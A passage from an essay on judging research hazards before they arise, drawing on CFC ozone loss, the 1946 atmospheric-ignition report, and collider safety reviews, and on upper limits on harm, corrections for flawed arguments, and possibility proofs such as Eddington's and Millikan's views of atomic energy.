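The astronomer Milan Ćirković is more optimistic. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes a map of all possible technologies that would show where the dangerous ones are before anyone develops them. Engineers build each technology in explicit steps from neighbouring ones, so he thinks it must always be possible to map technology. He places the burden of proof on anyone who denies this. He compares the mapmaker to a good car mechanic, who can find a fault among thousands of parts by knowing roughly what each group of parts does.

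But the mechanic works on a car that somebody has already designed. Ćirković also reminds sceptics of Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. This example counts against the map too, because a map drawn by Comte and his colleagues would have left out the method that proved him wrong. A partial map could still help the council by prompting reviewers to ask questions they had missed, but they couldn't treat its blank areas as safe.

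### Results that become dangerous in combination

In 1981 virologists published the complete genetic sequence of poliovirus. This was ordinary basic research, and a printed sequence cannot infect anyone. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group in New York announced that it had used the sequence to build infectious poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Chemists and companies, most of whom had no interest in polio, had made this possible by getting better at making DNA.

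A reviewer in 1981 could have foreseen this conditionally. Chemists had already built a small working gene, so the reviewer could have written that if they learned to make DNA thousands of letters long, the sequence would let them make the virus. Such a forecast only has to describe the later result by what it would do, as Campbell Swinton did with the missing component of television. This is impossible only when nobody can yet say what the later result would do. In that case, the people who fund the later result can better judge the combination, because they can see both results.

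The warning about CFCs also came from combining results. Rowland and Molina used Lovelock's measurements of the gas, along with reaction rates that others had measured in laboratories. Earlier in 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out the two chlorine reactions while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle.

Combining results gave people a new ability to make poliovirus, whereas the CFCs were going to damage the ozone layer whether or not anyone understood how. Keeping the polio sequence secret might have delayed the virus's synthesis, but withholding Lovelock's measurements would have delayed only the warning. A council that suppresses a result because somebody might combine it with another one therefore risks hiding a danger that already exists.

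### Defences that nobody has invented

How much harm a discovery does also depends on what people can do about it. A prediction that a pathogen would kill a billion people assumes that nobody will have a good enough vaccine in time, while a prediction that society will cope assumes that somebody will have an adequate response. Both depend on knowledge that people may or may not gain, so this problem affects warnings as much as reassurances.

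The reviewer can assume that a defence will arrive by a certain time and judge the hazard on that condition. Suppose that cases of a new disease double every five days and a vaccine takes 100 days to arrive. If nothing else slows the disease, cases will double 20 times by then, which multiplies them by about a million (2²⁰). A council can use this conditional judgment to decide how soon a vaccine would have to arrive, but not to predict how soon it will.

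In 1974 nobody could be sure how easily industry would find substitutes for CFCs. According to Cousins and colleagues, it found them quickly, though many turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013) recounts that 24 nations and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, committing themselves to cut CFC production.

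People can sometimes judge how difficult a defence would be before anyone has invented it. By 1987, air in the northern hemisphere contained about 250 molecules of CFC-11 per trillion. Since the gas was fairly evenly mixed, removing half of it by any method would have meant treating about half the atmosphere. People could therefore reasonably expect stopping emissions to be much easier than cleaning the air, even if they knew nothing about future cleaning methods.

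### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford made the best-known argument about ideas that people fail to have, in the book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Stanford argues against scientific realism, roughly the view that our best theories are approximately true, including their claims about things we cannot observe. The argument concerns eliminative inference, which Konstantinou (2022) defines in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* as reaching a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. For example, a mechanic who has ruled out the battery and the starter motor may conclude that the fuel pump is broken. This works only if the real fault was on the mechanic's list. The physicist Pierre Duhem had raised the same worry about physics, asking, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

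Stanford answers with a historical argument, which Votsis summarises in a review. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they held, and later scientists came up with those alternatives and accepted them. Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Charles Darwin's. Because this has happened so often, Stanford expects that today's scientists are also missing serious alternatives to their theories.

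In *What you don't know can't hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) accepts nearly all of this but denies that it defeats realism. Chakravartty thinks parts of a theory can be secure even if the whole is not, especially when people know enough about causes to manipulate something systematically. Physicists from J. J. Thomson to Niels Bohr disagreed about what electrons were, but they all believed in negative charge and could use it in experiments. Stanford had objected that people can identify the secure parts only by seeing which ones later scientists kept. Chakravartty replies that people can identify them in advance by checking whether they have detailed causal knowledge.

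This is a good defence of individual findings, and the refrigerant case supports it. Midgley's toxicity results still held after the discovery of ozone loss, and so did the reaction rates that chemists had measured for other purposes. But to claim that there are no other dangers, scientists also need a complete list of the possibilities, and Chakravartty agrees that they rarely have one.

Muntean (2022), in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*, tries to reduce the number of alternatives we have to take seriously by appealing to the unifications scientists can expect and the inconsistencies they can avoid. A reviewer can similarly ignore any imagined hazard that would violate well-tested physics. This would not have helped with CFCs, because the destruction of ozone was consistent with the physics and chemistry of the 1930s.

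Stanford's history may not apply as well to hazards, because its examples are fundamental theories, many of which scientists have replaced. Most products that passed their safety tests have not gone on to threaten the planet, and we remember CFCs partly because they were unusual. So the history of safety testing suggests that claims of safety are sometimes badly wrong, but not that they usually are.

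### One route or all of them

A warning is the claim that some route leads from a line of research to serious harm. A reviewer can support it by describing one such route and giving good evidence for each step. An all-clear verdict is the judgment that a line of research holds no catastrophic danger, which means that no such route exists. Supporting that verdict by checking routes would require checking all of them, including any that nobody has thought of.

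A warning can be right even when it misses an important mechanism. In 1974 Rowland and Molina calculated that CFCs would destroy ozone. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported enormous springtime losses of ozone over Antarctica. Average October readings at their station had fallen from between 300 and 320 units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Rowland called this the greatest surprise in the whole affair. The losses depended on reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which the 1974 calculations had not included. Rowland and Molina's warning was right even though it missed the mechanism behind the most dramatic damage, but an all-clear that missed the same mechanism would have been wrong.

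An all-clear verdict is difficult to justify even for known routes to harm. Suppose reviewers examine 20 independent routes and reduce their estimate of each one's probability to 0.5%. The chance that at least one is real is still 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, without counting anything the reviewers haven't thought of. The best way to address this problem is to find an upper limit, a calculation or observation showing that the harm cannot exceed a certain size by any route.

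The argument does not require the council to side with everyone who gives a warning. Almost anyone can invent a route from almost any research to disaster, and many such routes include a very unlikely step. The council also cannot demand an all-clear verdict before it funds anything, because hardly any proposal could meet that standard. Every proposal might cause harm through a mechanism no one has conceived, and so might the alternatives. If General Motors had refused to sell Freon in 1930 because it might have some unknown effect, families would have kept using refrigerators that contained sulfur dioxide, a toxic gas.

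To hold unknown dangers against one proposal in particular, a reviewer has to show that they would be worse there than elsewhere. Cousins and colleagues offer one way to do this for chemicals, which is to ask how long they last. If people release a tonne of a chemical every day, and degradation is the only thing that removes it, the amount in the environment levels off at

1 tonne per day × half-life in days ÷ 0.693.

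If a tonne of a chemical is released every day, the amount in the environment levels off at about 2.9 tonnes if its half-life is two days, and about 2,900 tonnes if its half-life is 2,000 days. If the longer-lived chemical turns out to be harmful and releases stop, a quarter of that amount will still be there 11 years later. This can be calculated without knowing what the harm would be. Cousins and colleagues conclude that high persistence alone should be enough reason to regulate a chemical.

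That proposal would catch some harmless chemicals, because persistence shows only that an unknown effect, if there is one, will be widespread and slow to reverse. MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*, found that the hardest task is to rank chemicals by how likely they are to have an unknown effect on a vital Earth process. Still, the test would have singled out CFCs decades before anyone linked them to ozone loss. The council could ask a similar question about its bacterium. The amount of a persistent chemical starts to fall when people stop releasing it, but a bacterium that can live in soil may go on multiplying.

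## Setting upper limits on harm from physical law

Suppose the laboratory puts the council's bacterium in a sealed tank that contains 10 grams of carbon in total. Living things do not create atoms, so the bacteria can never contain more than 10 grams of carbon, whatever genes they have and whatever biologists later discover about them. A reviewer can set this limit without listing the ways the bacterium might grow.

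The limit covers mechanisms nobody has thought of yet because the law behind it applies to them too. If no chemical process creates carbon atoms, then none discovered in 2060 will either. A later discovery could invalidate the limit only by showing that one of its premises is false, for instance that the law has an exception or that the tank leaks.

A limit also has to be low enough to help. In open soil, the same reasoning gives a limit based on all the carbon the bacterium can reach, which is far too high to reassure the council. Even in the tank, the limit covers the quantity of bacteria, not how poisonous they are.

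An upper limit on harm can come from a well-tested theory, or from observing that natural events at least as violent as the experiment have already happened many times without harm.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might destroy the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb heated the air enough to start this fusion, the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely, but that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

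The first bomb test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere. In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument for safety in a classified Los Alamos report. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss occurs when electrons take energy from the hot nuclei and emit it as X-rays, which escape because air is so transparent to them. The report's "safety factor" is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production, so the reaction dies out if the factor stays above 1.

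Where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the highest yield they thought likely. The forum essay *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* summarizes their results. At lower temperatures, the air would lose energy thousands of times faster than it gained it. This ratio of loss to gain, the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 at over 100 billion degrees.

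A factor of 1.6 is small enough that a few wrong assumptions could eliminate it, but no bomb could heat enough air to the temperature where the margin is that thin. The particles that carry most of the energy from fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so a ball of hot air with a smaller radius would lose them before they could heat it. A ball with a radius of 57 metres contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At that temperature, each nucleus would have an average of about 15 MeV, for a total of 6 × 10³² MeV. The first bomb released about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, roughly a millionth of the energy needed. At most 1% of that release could have heated the air in the right way, so the bomb was too weak by a factor of about 100 million.

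Larger bombs would reduce this second margin, but the electrons in a larger ball of hot air would also lose energy to the escaping light. According to the essay, this could raise the safety factor by up to 340%. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily such nuclei fuse, and physicists there found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that a runaway reaction in the oceans would require about twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

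This limit depends more than it first appears to on a list of known reactions. The reasoning about energy gains and losses is general, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could calculate gains only for reactions they knew about. They admitted a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and called for more work. They could have avoided the list by using the total energy that all the nitrogen in the atmosphere could release, but that limit would be far too high to reassure anyone. Their list was still a good one, because air contains only a few common elements and physicists could go through them all.

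Wiescher and Langanke point out that the report left out one reaction. Neutrons from a bomb turn some nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air. This reaction could not have ignited the atmosphere, so the limit still held, but a limit on one kind of harm does not cover other kinds.

### Experiments that nature has already done

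Bethe gave a simpler argument in a 1946 essay, reissued as Bethe (2020). The material around an atomic bomb stays much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, which is at about 20 million degrees. Nuclear reactions around the bomb must therefore be less frequent than in stars, which take billions of years to use up their fuel.

Physicists later used the same kind of argument for particle colliders. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared it would make a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a physicist who tried to calm them drew attention to another danger, the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks that might convert any ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter. A third fear was that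 empty space might not be in its most stable state. A violent enough collision could then start a change that spread at the speed of light and destroyed everything in its path.

Four physicists examined all three for the laboratory: Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. For the danger to empty space, they relied on cosmic rays, the fast particles that fly through space and sometimes hit each other. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between heavy nuclei had already happened close enough for us to have felt the effects. If none of N collisions has caused a disaster, the chance per collision is probably not much more than 1/N. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so the chance of a disaster over its lifetime is at most about

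2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

That figure is for iron nuclei. Gold and similarly heavy nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer in cosmic rays, and each collision needs two of them, so about 10¹⁰ times fewer such collisions have occurred in nature. This raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still tiny. The calculation doesn't require knowing how empty space might change.

The risk from strangelets was harder to bound. Cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface without destroying the Moon. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it makes flies off at high speed and may break up before it can do harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

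Arnon Dar and colleagues tried to fix this in 1999 by considering head-on collisions in space. Any dangerous strangelets from these would eventually enter new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. They calculated from the rarity of supernovae that the risk was less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of running RHIC. Others replied that a strangelet might last long enough to cause a catastrophe on Earth and still decay long before it reached a star.

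Jaffe and colleagues thought this far-fetched, and wrote that "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They relied mainly on theory, which implied that each of the four conditions for a dangerous strangelet was unlikely. An observational limit therefore also needs some theory to show that the natural process resembles the experiment in the relevant ways.

### Stable black holes

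The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, raised similar fears in 2008. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated how many cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had hit the Earth. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them hit each square centimetre every second. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so the total is

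5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ = 3.5 × 10²².

The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two largest detectors. Cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme more than 100,000 times on Earth and about 10³¹ times in the visible universe.

Black holes needed a separate argument. In 1999, Jaffe and colleagues had dismissed them on the grounds that gravity between particles is far too weak to make one. Frank Wilczek, a member of the Brookhaven group, had given similar reasons, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined them. In some theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes strong at very short distances, so the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed.

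*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) starts by assuming that the black holes do not evaporate. Any with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so cosmic rays would already have left many there. An uncharged one made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth, but a slower one made at the LHC might stay and grow, so the Earth's survival does not show that uncharged black holes from the LHC would be harmless.

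So Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. What happens next depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to the ordinary one. They measured this in ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and reached two results:

- If the distance is less than about 200 ångströms, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies.
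- If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Every distance is below 200 or above 15, so at least one result always applies. To be safe, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars. A black hole can grow large only by pulling in matter from much further away than its own width, and physicists have tested the laws well at those distances, so Giddings and Mangano did not need to know what happens inside it.

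This limit covers only collisions like those at the LHC. A proposed collider with about seven times the energy required a new astrophysical analysis, which Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) carried out in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*.

### The bias of survivors

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival is poor evidence that it is safe. Suppose disasters destroy 999 of every 1,000 inhabited planets. The people on the remaining planet will find no such disaster in their past, and may wrongly conclude that these disasters are rare.

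They answered the problem by looking at objects whose destruction we would have survived. If black holes or strangelets often destroyed planets, we should see some sign of it among the other planets and the oldest stars. The white dwarfs in Giddings and Mangano's argument are also good evidence because we would still be here to notice if they were missing.

Nobody could see a change in empty space coming if it spread at the speed of light, so Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk using the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such changes were common, they would have destroyed most regions of space early on, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen less than once per billion years in any one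 place. They combined this with the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as likely as a collider to cause such a disaster, and concluded that the risk from colliders was at most one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected to both steps in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. Most of these disasters can destroy a planet only after it has formed, so a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early. The Earth's formation date is then no evidence either way. Kent is right about black holes and strangelets, but a change in empty space would also destroy the region where a planet was going to form, so the argument still works for that danger. In their longer version, Tegmark and Bostrom use the formation date only for that danger, and they thank Kent for finding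 loopholes in an earlier version.

Kent's other, more damaging objection is that the Brookhaven review, on its most cautious assumptions, showed only that natural collisions were 10 times as likely as a collider to cause a disaster. That would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ per year. With about 6 billion people alive at the time, this means 0.6 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.006 at Tegmark and Bostrom's limit. Neither figure includes future generations. Kent doubted that even the lower risk was acceptable.

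### How limits fail

A limit is only as reliable as its premises. Kelvin calculated a limit on the Sun's age, though he allowed that the Sun might have a source of heat then unknown. He wrote in 1862 that the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years, and almost certainly for less than 500 million. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, so even the 500 million figure was too low by a factor of nine.

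Kelvin also calculated the Earth's age from the rate at which it loses heat. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives his result as 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true age, and attributes the error to radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. That is only part of the explanation. Kelvin could also have allowed for an interior that flows and carries heat upwards, but he did not. His former assistant John Perry showed in 1895 that the Earth could be much older if its interior behaved this way.

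Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, involved a mistake of the second sort. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. The predicted yield was five to six megatons according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, four to eight according to Ord and colleagues, and six according to a dossier quoted by Pierce (2024) in *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*. About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which the bomb's designers expected to react. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as almost inert, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

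Six megatons was the designers' best estimate, not an upper limit. To set a limit, they could have assumed that all the lithium reacted, just as the 1946 report assumed that nitrogen fused as readily as possible. A council should therefore ask whether a reassuring figure is the researchers' best estimate or an upper limit.

Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and in the calculation. They class the unknown radioactivity as a failure of theory and the lithium-7 as a failure of the model. Their examples of calculation errors include a mismatch between imperial and metric units in two pieces of software, which caused NASA to lose a spacecraft in 1999.

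The Brookhaven review also seems to contain a calculation error. A mass M squeezed into a radius R becomes a black hole when 2GM/Rc² reaches 1, where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues put this ratio at 10⁻²² for RHIC, but the mass and radius they give, about 1.8 × 10⁻²³ kilograms and 10⁻¹⁷ metres, make it about 3 × 10⁻³³. The error did no harm because it overstated the danger, but an equally large error in the other direction could have hidden a real problem.

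### Allowing for a flaw

A safety calculation gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues correct for this with a standard rule of probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The council thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is

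10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Making the calculated risk smaller after that hardly reduces the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example above lowers the total risk by only about a tenth of one per cent.

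One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and papers can have serious flaws without being retracted. They also note that the strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the total chance of error would be about 0.3%, far more than the calculated risk. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent considers even a one in a million chance of error alarmingly high when the whole planet is at stake.

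The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues show how much depends on it at the LHC. If we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the total risk must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume a risk that low without a substantial argument.

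This seems too pessimistic to me if it means starting from ignorance, since a flawed proof that something is safe does not make that thing dangerous.

Jaffe and colleagues made a similar point about strangelets: the assumptions that would let a dangerous strangelet escape the cosmic-ray limits would not make one more likely to appear. To estimate the risk if the safety argument is flawed, the council could ask how worried it would be if nobody had ever offered that argument. It would hardly worry about a dropped pencil, but it might worry about collisions unlike any that people had studied. The Earth has survived since the LHC began its high-energy collisions in 2010, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, nobody would have been left to observe any other outcome.

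Adding a second argument can reduce the risk much more than refining the first. Suppose two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if both fail. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail one time in a million, which adds one in a billion to the total risk. But if the second argument fails one time in ten when the first does, perhaps because both use the same theory, the added risk is one in ten million. Giddings and Mangano's case for the LHC's safety uses several arguments in this way. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge and stop inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived. If they don't keep a charge, the survival of dense stars shows that they are harmless.

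### Which limits to trust

The most reliable limits use few steps, rely on laws tested under similar conditions, and leave a wide margin. The limit on carbon in a sealed tank meets all three criteria. The cosmic-ray limit on changes in empty space takes a few more steps, but even if it were wrong by a factor of a trillion, the risk would be only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The 1946 report's safety factor of 1.6 was weak protection on its own, but the bomb's energy also fell short by a factor of 100 million, too much for almost any arithmetic error to matter. A wide margin gives less protection against a false premise, as Kelvin's case shows.

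An AI system can help most with the calculations. It can redo every step, check the units and try different values for uncertain quantities. It would probably have caught the Brookhaven slip in seconds. AI systems already write research proofs that a program such as Lean can check line by line. But a checked proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The Castle Bravo prediction would still have been wrong if somebody had checked the calculation in this way without questioning the premise about lithium-7.

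An AI system can also look for flaws in the model by searching the literature for reactions that the researchers left out, or by making the strongest case it can for danger. Ord and colleagues recommend having a separate "red team" make that case, and Kent took a similar approach in the strangelet paper. Flaws in the theory are harder to find, because finding them may require a concept that nobody has, including the AI system.

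Suppose half of the one in a thousand chance of a flaw comes from the calculation, 30% from the model and 20% from the theory. If an AI system cuts the chance of a flaw in the calculation by 90% and in the model by half, but doesn't change the chance of a flaw in the theory, the overall chance of a flaw falls to 0.4 in a thousand. In the earlier example, the total risk would fall from about one in a million to 0.4 in a million. Running ten copies of the same system would not multiply the benefit by ten, because they would tend to miss the same flaws.

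In many fields, physical law sets no useful upper limit on harm. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits do not cover disasters that need new technology, and give engineered microorganisms as an example. Enormous numbers of bacteria have arisen in nature, but only those that could evolve from earlier ones, so the natural record does not cover everything a laboratory might design. Physical limits on growth are also too high to help, because a microbe can multiply as long as it finds food.

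AI research has the same problem. Physics limits how much calculation a computer can do with a given amount of energy, but nobody knows how little calculation would be enough to do great harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities must therefore come from expert judgement, however imprecise and contested it is. It adds that the proposed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. The correction for flawed arguments would change them little, because it matters most when the claimed risk is close to zero.

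## Showing that a danger is possible before anyone can build it

A reviewer may be able to show that a particular danger is possible even where physics sets no useful upper limit on harm. In 2016, Japanese researchers reported a bacterium that lives on PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. People could then know that an organism can digest PET without being able to design one themselves.

A possibility proof uses known science to show that something can exist or be built, though nobody can build it yet. The simplest kind points to an example in nature. Birds showed that things heavier than air can fly, long before people could build airplanes. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* makes a similar argument about machines the size of molecules. Every living cell contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and many proteins work as motors, pumps or cables.

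An example from nature supports only claims about things that resemble it, so people have to calculate whether less similar things are possible. Birds did not show that a machine could carry a person, and a ribosome, which works in water and makes soft proteins, is weak evidence that anyone could build tiny gears out of diamond.

### Exploratory engineering

The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler calls such calculation exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his explanation that it resembles the first phase of ordinary design, but aims to find out what later manufacturers could make rather than to make a product. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, whom Ćirković quotes, define it as "the art of figuring out what techniques are compatible with known physics" and within plausible reach of future scientists.

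Drexler's favourite example is the rocket. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large one, but the physics was well understood. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the main equation in 1903:

v = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after burning the fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.5 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen can produce an exhaust speed of more than 4 kilometres per second, but a cautious designer might assume only 3. Suppose the rocket has three stages, and that during each burn its mass falls to a third of what it was. The total speed is then

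3 × 3 × ln 3 ≈ 9.9 kilometres per second,

which is enough. The designer still doesn't know how to make the pumps or weld the tanks. The spare exhaust speed leaves room for parts that turn out heavier or less efficient than expected.

A manufacturer would try to trim such margins to save money, but an exploratory engineer can keep them because nobody is going to build the design. The other rules are to use only established physics and to claim only a lower limit on what engineers will be able to do. Later discoveries may produce a much better rocket, but the crude one will still work unless one of the premises behind its design is false. Popper's argument therefore doesn't apply to a sound possibility proof, which describes one thing in present concepts and doesn't predict what else people may invent.

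Someone proving that a danger is possible should understate what nature or engineers can do, which is the opposite of what setting an upper limit requires. The 1946 report's generous assumption about how readily nitrogen fuses would have been useless for proving that the air could burn.

Proving that a danger is possible also doesn't show when someone will be able to build it. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* claims that people could have conceived and analysed molecular nanotechnology forty years earlier from the science they already had, though they could not have built it. If so, a correct analysis could have existed for decades without showing when the danger would become real.

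### Stars as evidence, 1920

The history of atomic energy shows what a possibility proof can establish at each stage and what must wait until later. On 24 August 1920, the astronomer Arthur Eddington gave an address to the British Association in Cardiff, which *Nature* printed nine days later as *The Internal Constitution of the Stars*. He argued that a star must draw on some vast store of energy, which "can scarcely be other than the subatomic energy" in all matter (quoted in Today in Science History). He added that if stars use this energy freely, people are a little closer to controlling it for the well-being of the human race, "or for its suicide" (quoted in *Eddington in Cardiff 100 years ago today*, 2020).

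Eddington developed the argument in a 1926 book, also called *The internal constitution of the stars*. Francis Aston had found that a helium atom weighs about 0.8% less than the hydrogen needed to make it. Einstein's equation E = mc² implies that turning one gram of hydrogen into helium releases about 7 × 10¹¹ joules, as much as burning 24 tonnes of coal. Critics objected that stars were not hot enough for this. Eddington told them to "go and find a hotter place", because the helium we handle must have been put together somewhere.

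He was right, though nobody could yet explain how hydrogen nuclei overcome their electrical repulsion inside a star. Physicists worked that out only in the late 1920s, using quantum mechanics.

A well-informed person in 1920 could judge that matter contains enough energy for enormous destruction and that stars very probably release it. But they had no way to tell whether anyone would ever release it on Earth, where no laboratory has a star's gravity to hold hot gas together. Eddington's remark about suicide was a reasonable warning about a possibility, though it didn't explain how anyone could release the energy.

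### Millikan's reassurance, 1928

The most confident reply came from Robert Millikan, who had won the Nobel Prize for measuring the charge of the electron. In a New York address on 4 September 1928, published as *Available Energy*, he mocked the fear that a scientist might one day touch off a fuse and blow up the globe, calling it "a foolish bugaboo".

(Rescher quotes a similar remark by Millikan and places it after a 1950 book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, *Science and Life*. Soddy published that book in 1920. The date matters, because in 1950 Millikan would have been denying the existence of atomic energy five years after Hiroshima.)

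Millikan based his argument on atomic weights. A nucleus can release energy by breaking up only if the pieces weigh less than the whole. Aston's measurements implied that no element with an atomic weight below about 100 could release energy by ejecting an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), as radium does. Those elements make up more than 99% of all matter. The heavy radioactive elements could release energy, but Millikan dismissed them as "necessarily negligible in quantity".

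Millikan was right about the common elements, and this was a good reason not to expect the globe to explode. But it was not enough to rule out atomic disintegration as an energy source, as he also did. Although uranium makes up only a few parts per million of the Earth's crust, it is plentiful enough for a weapon, and mining companies now extract tens of thousands of tonnes of it a year.

Millikan also considered only one way for a heavy nucleus to break up, by ejecting an alpha particle. Aston's measurements implied that a very heavy nucleus would release far more energy by splitting into two medium-sized ones. The physicist Lise Meitner made a calculation of this sort in 1938. Millikan could have made a rough version ten years earlier, since it needs only the masses and the idea of a nucleus breaking in two. He also thought that atoms were built up from hydrogen "not at all in the stars",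 so he rejected the natural example that Eddington had relied on.

In 1928, physicists could calculate the energy released by any nuclear change whose products they could name, but they had no practical way to cause one. Nuclei have a positive charge, so they repelled the positively charged particles that physicists were firing at them.

### Moonshine and the chain reaction, 1933

James Chadwick removed that obstacle in 1932 by discovering the neutron, which has no charge and can enter a nucleus without being repelled. Ernest Rutherford, who directed the laboratory where Chadwick worked, had made a detailed and successful content forecast in 1920 when he proposed that such a particle existed.

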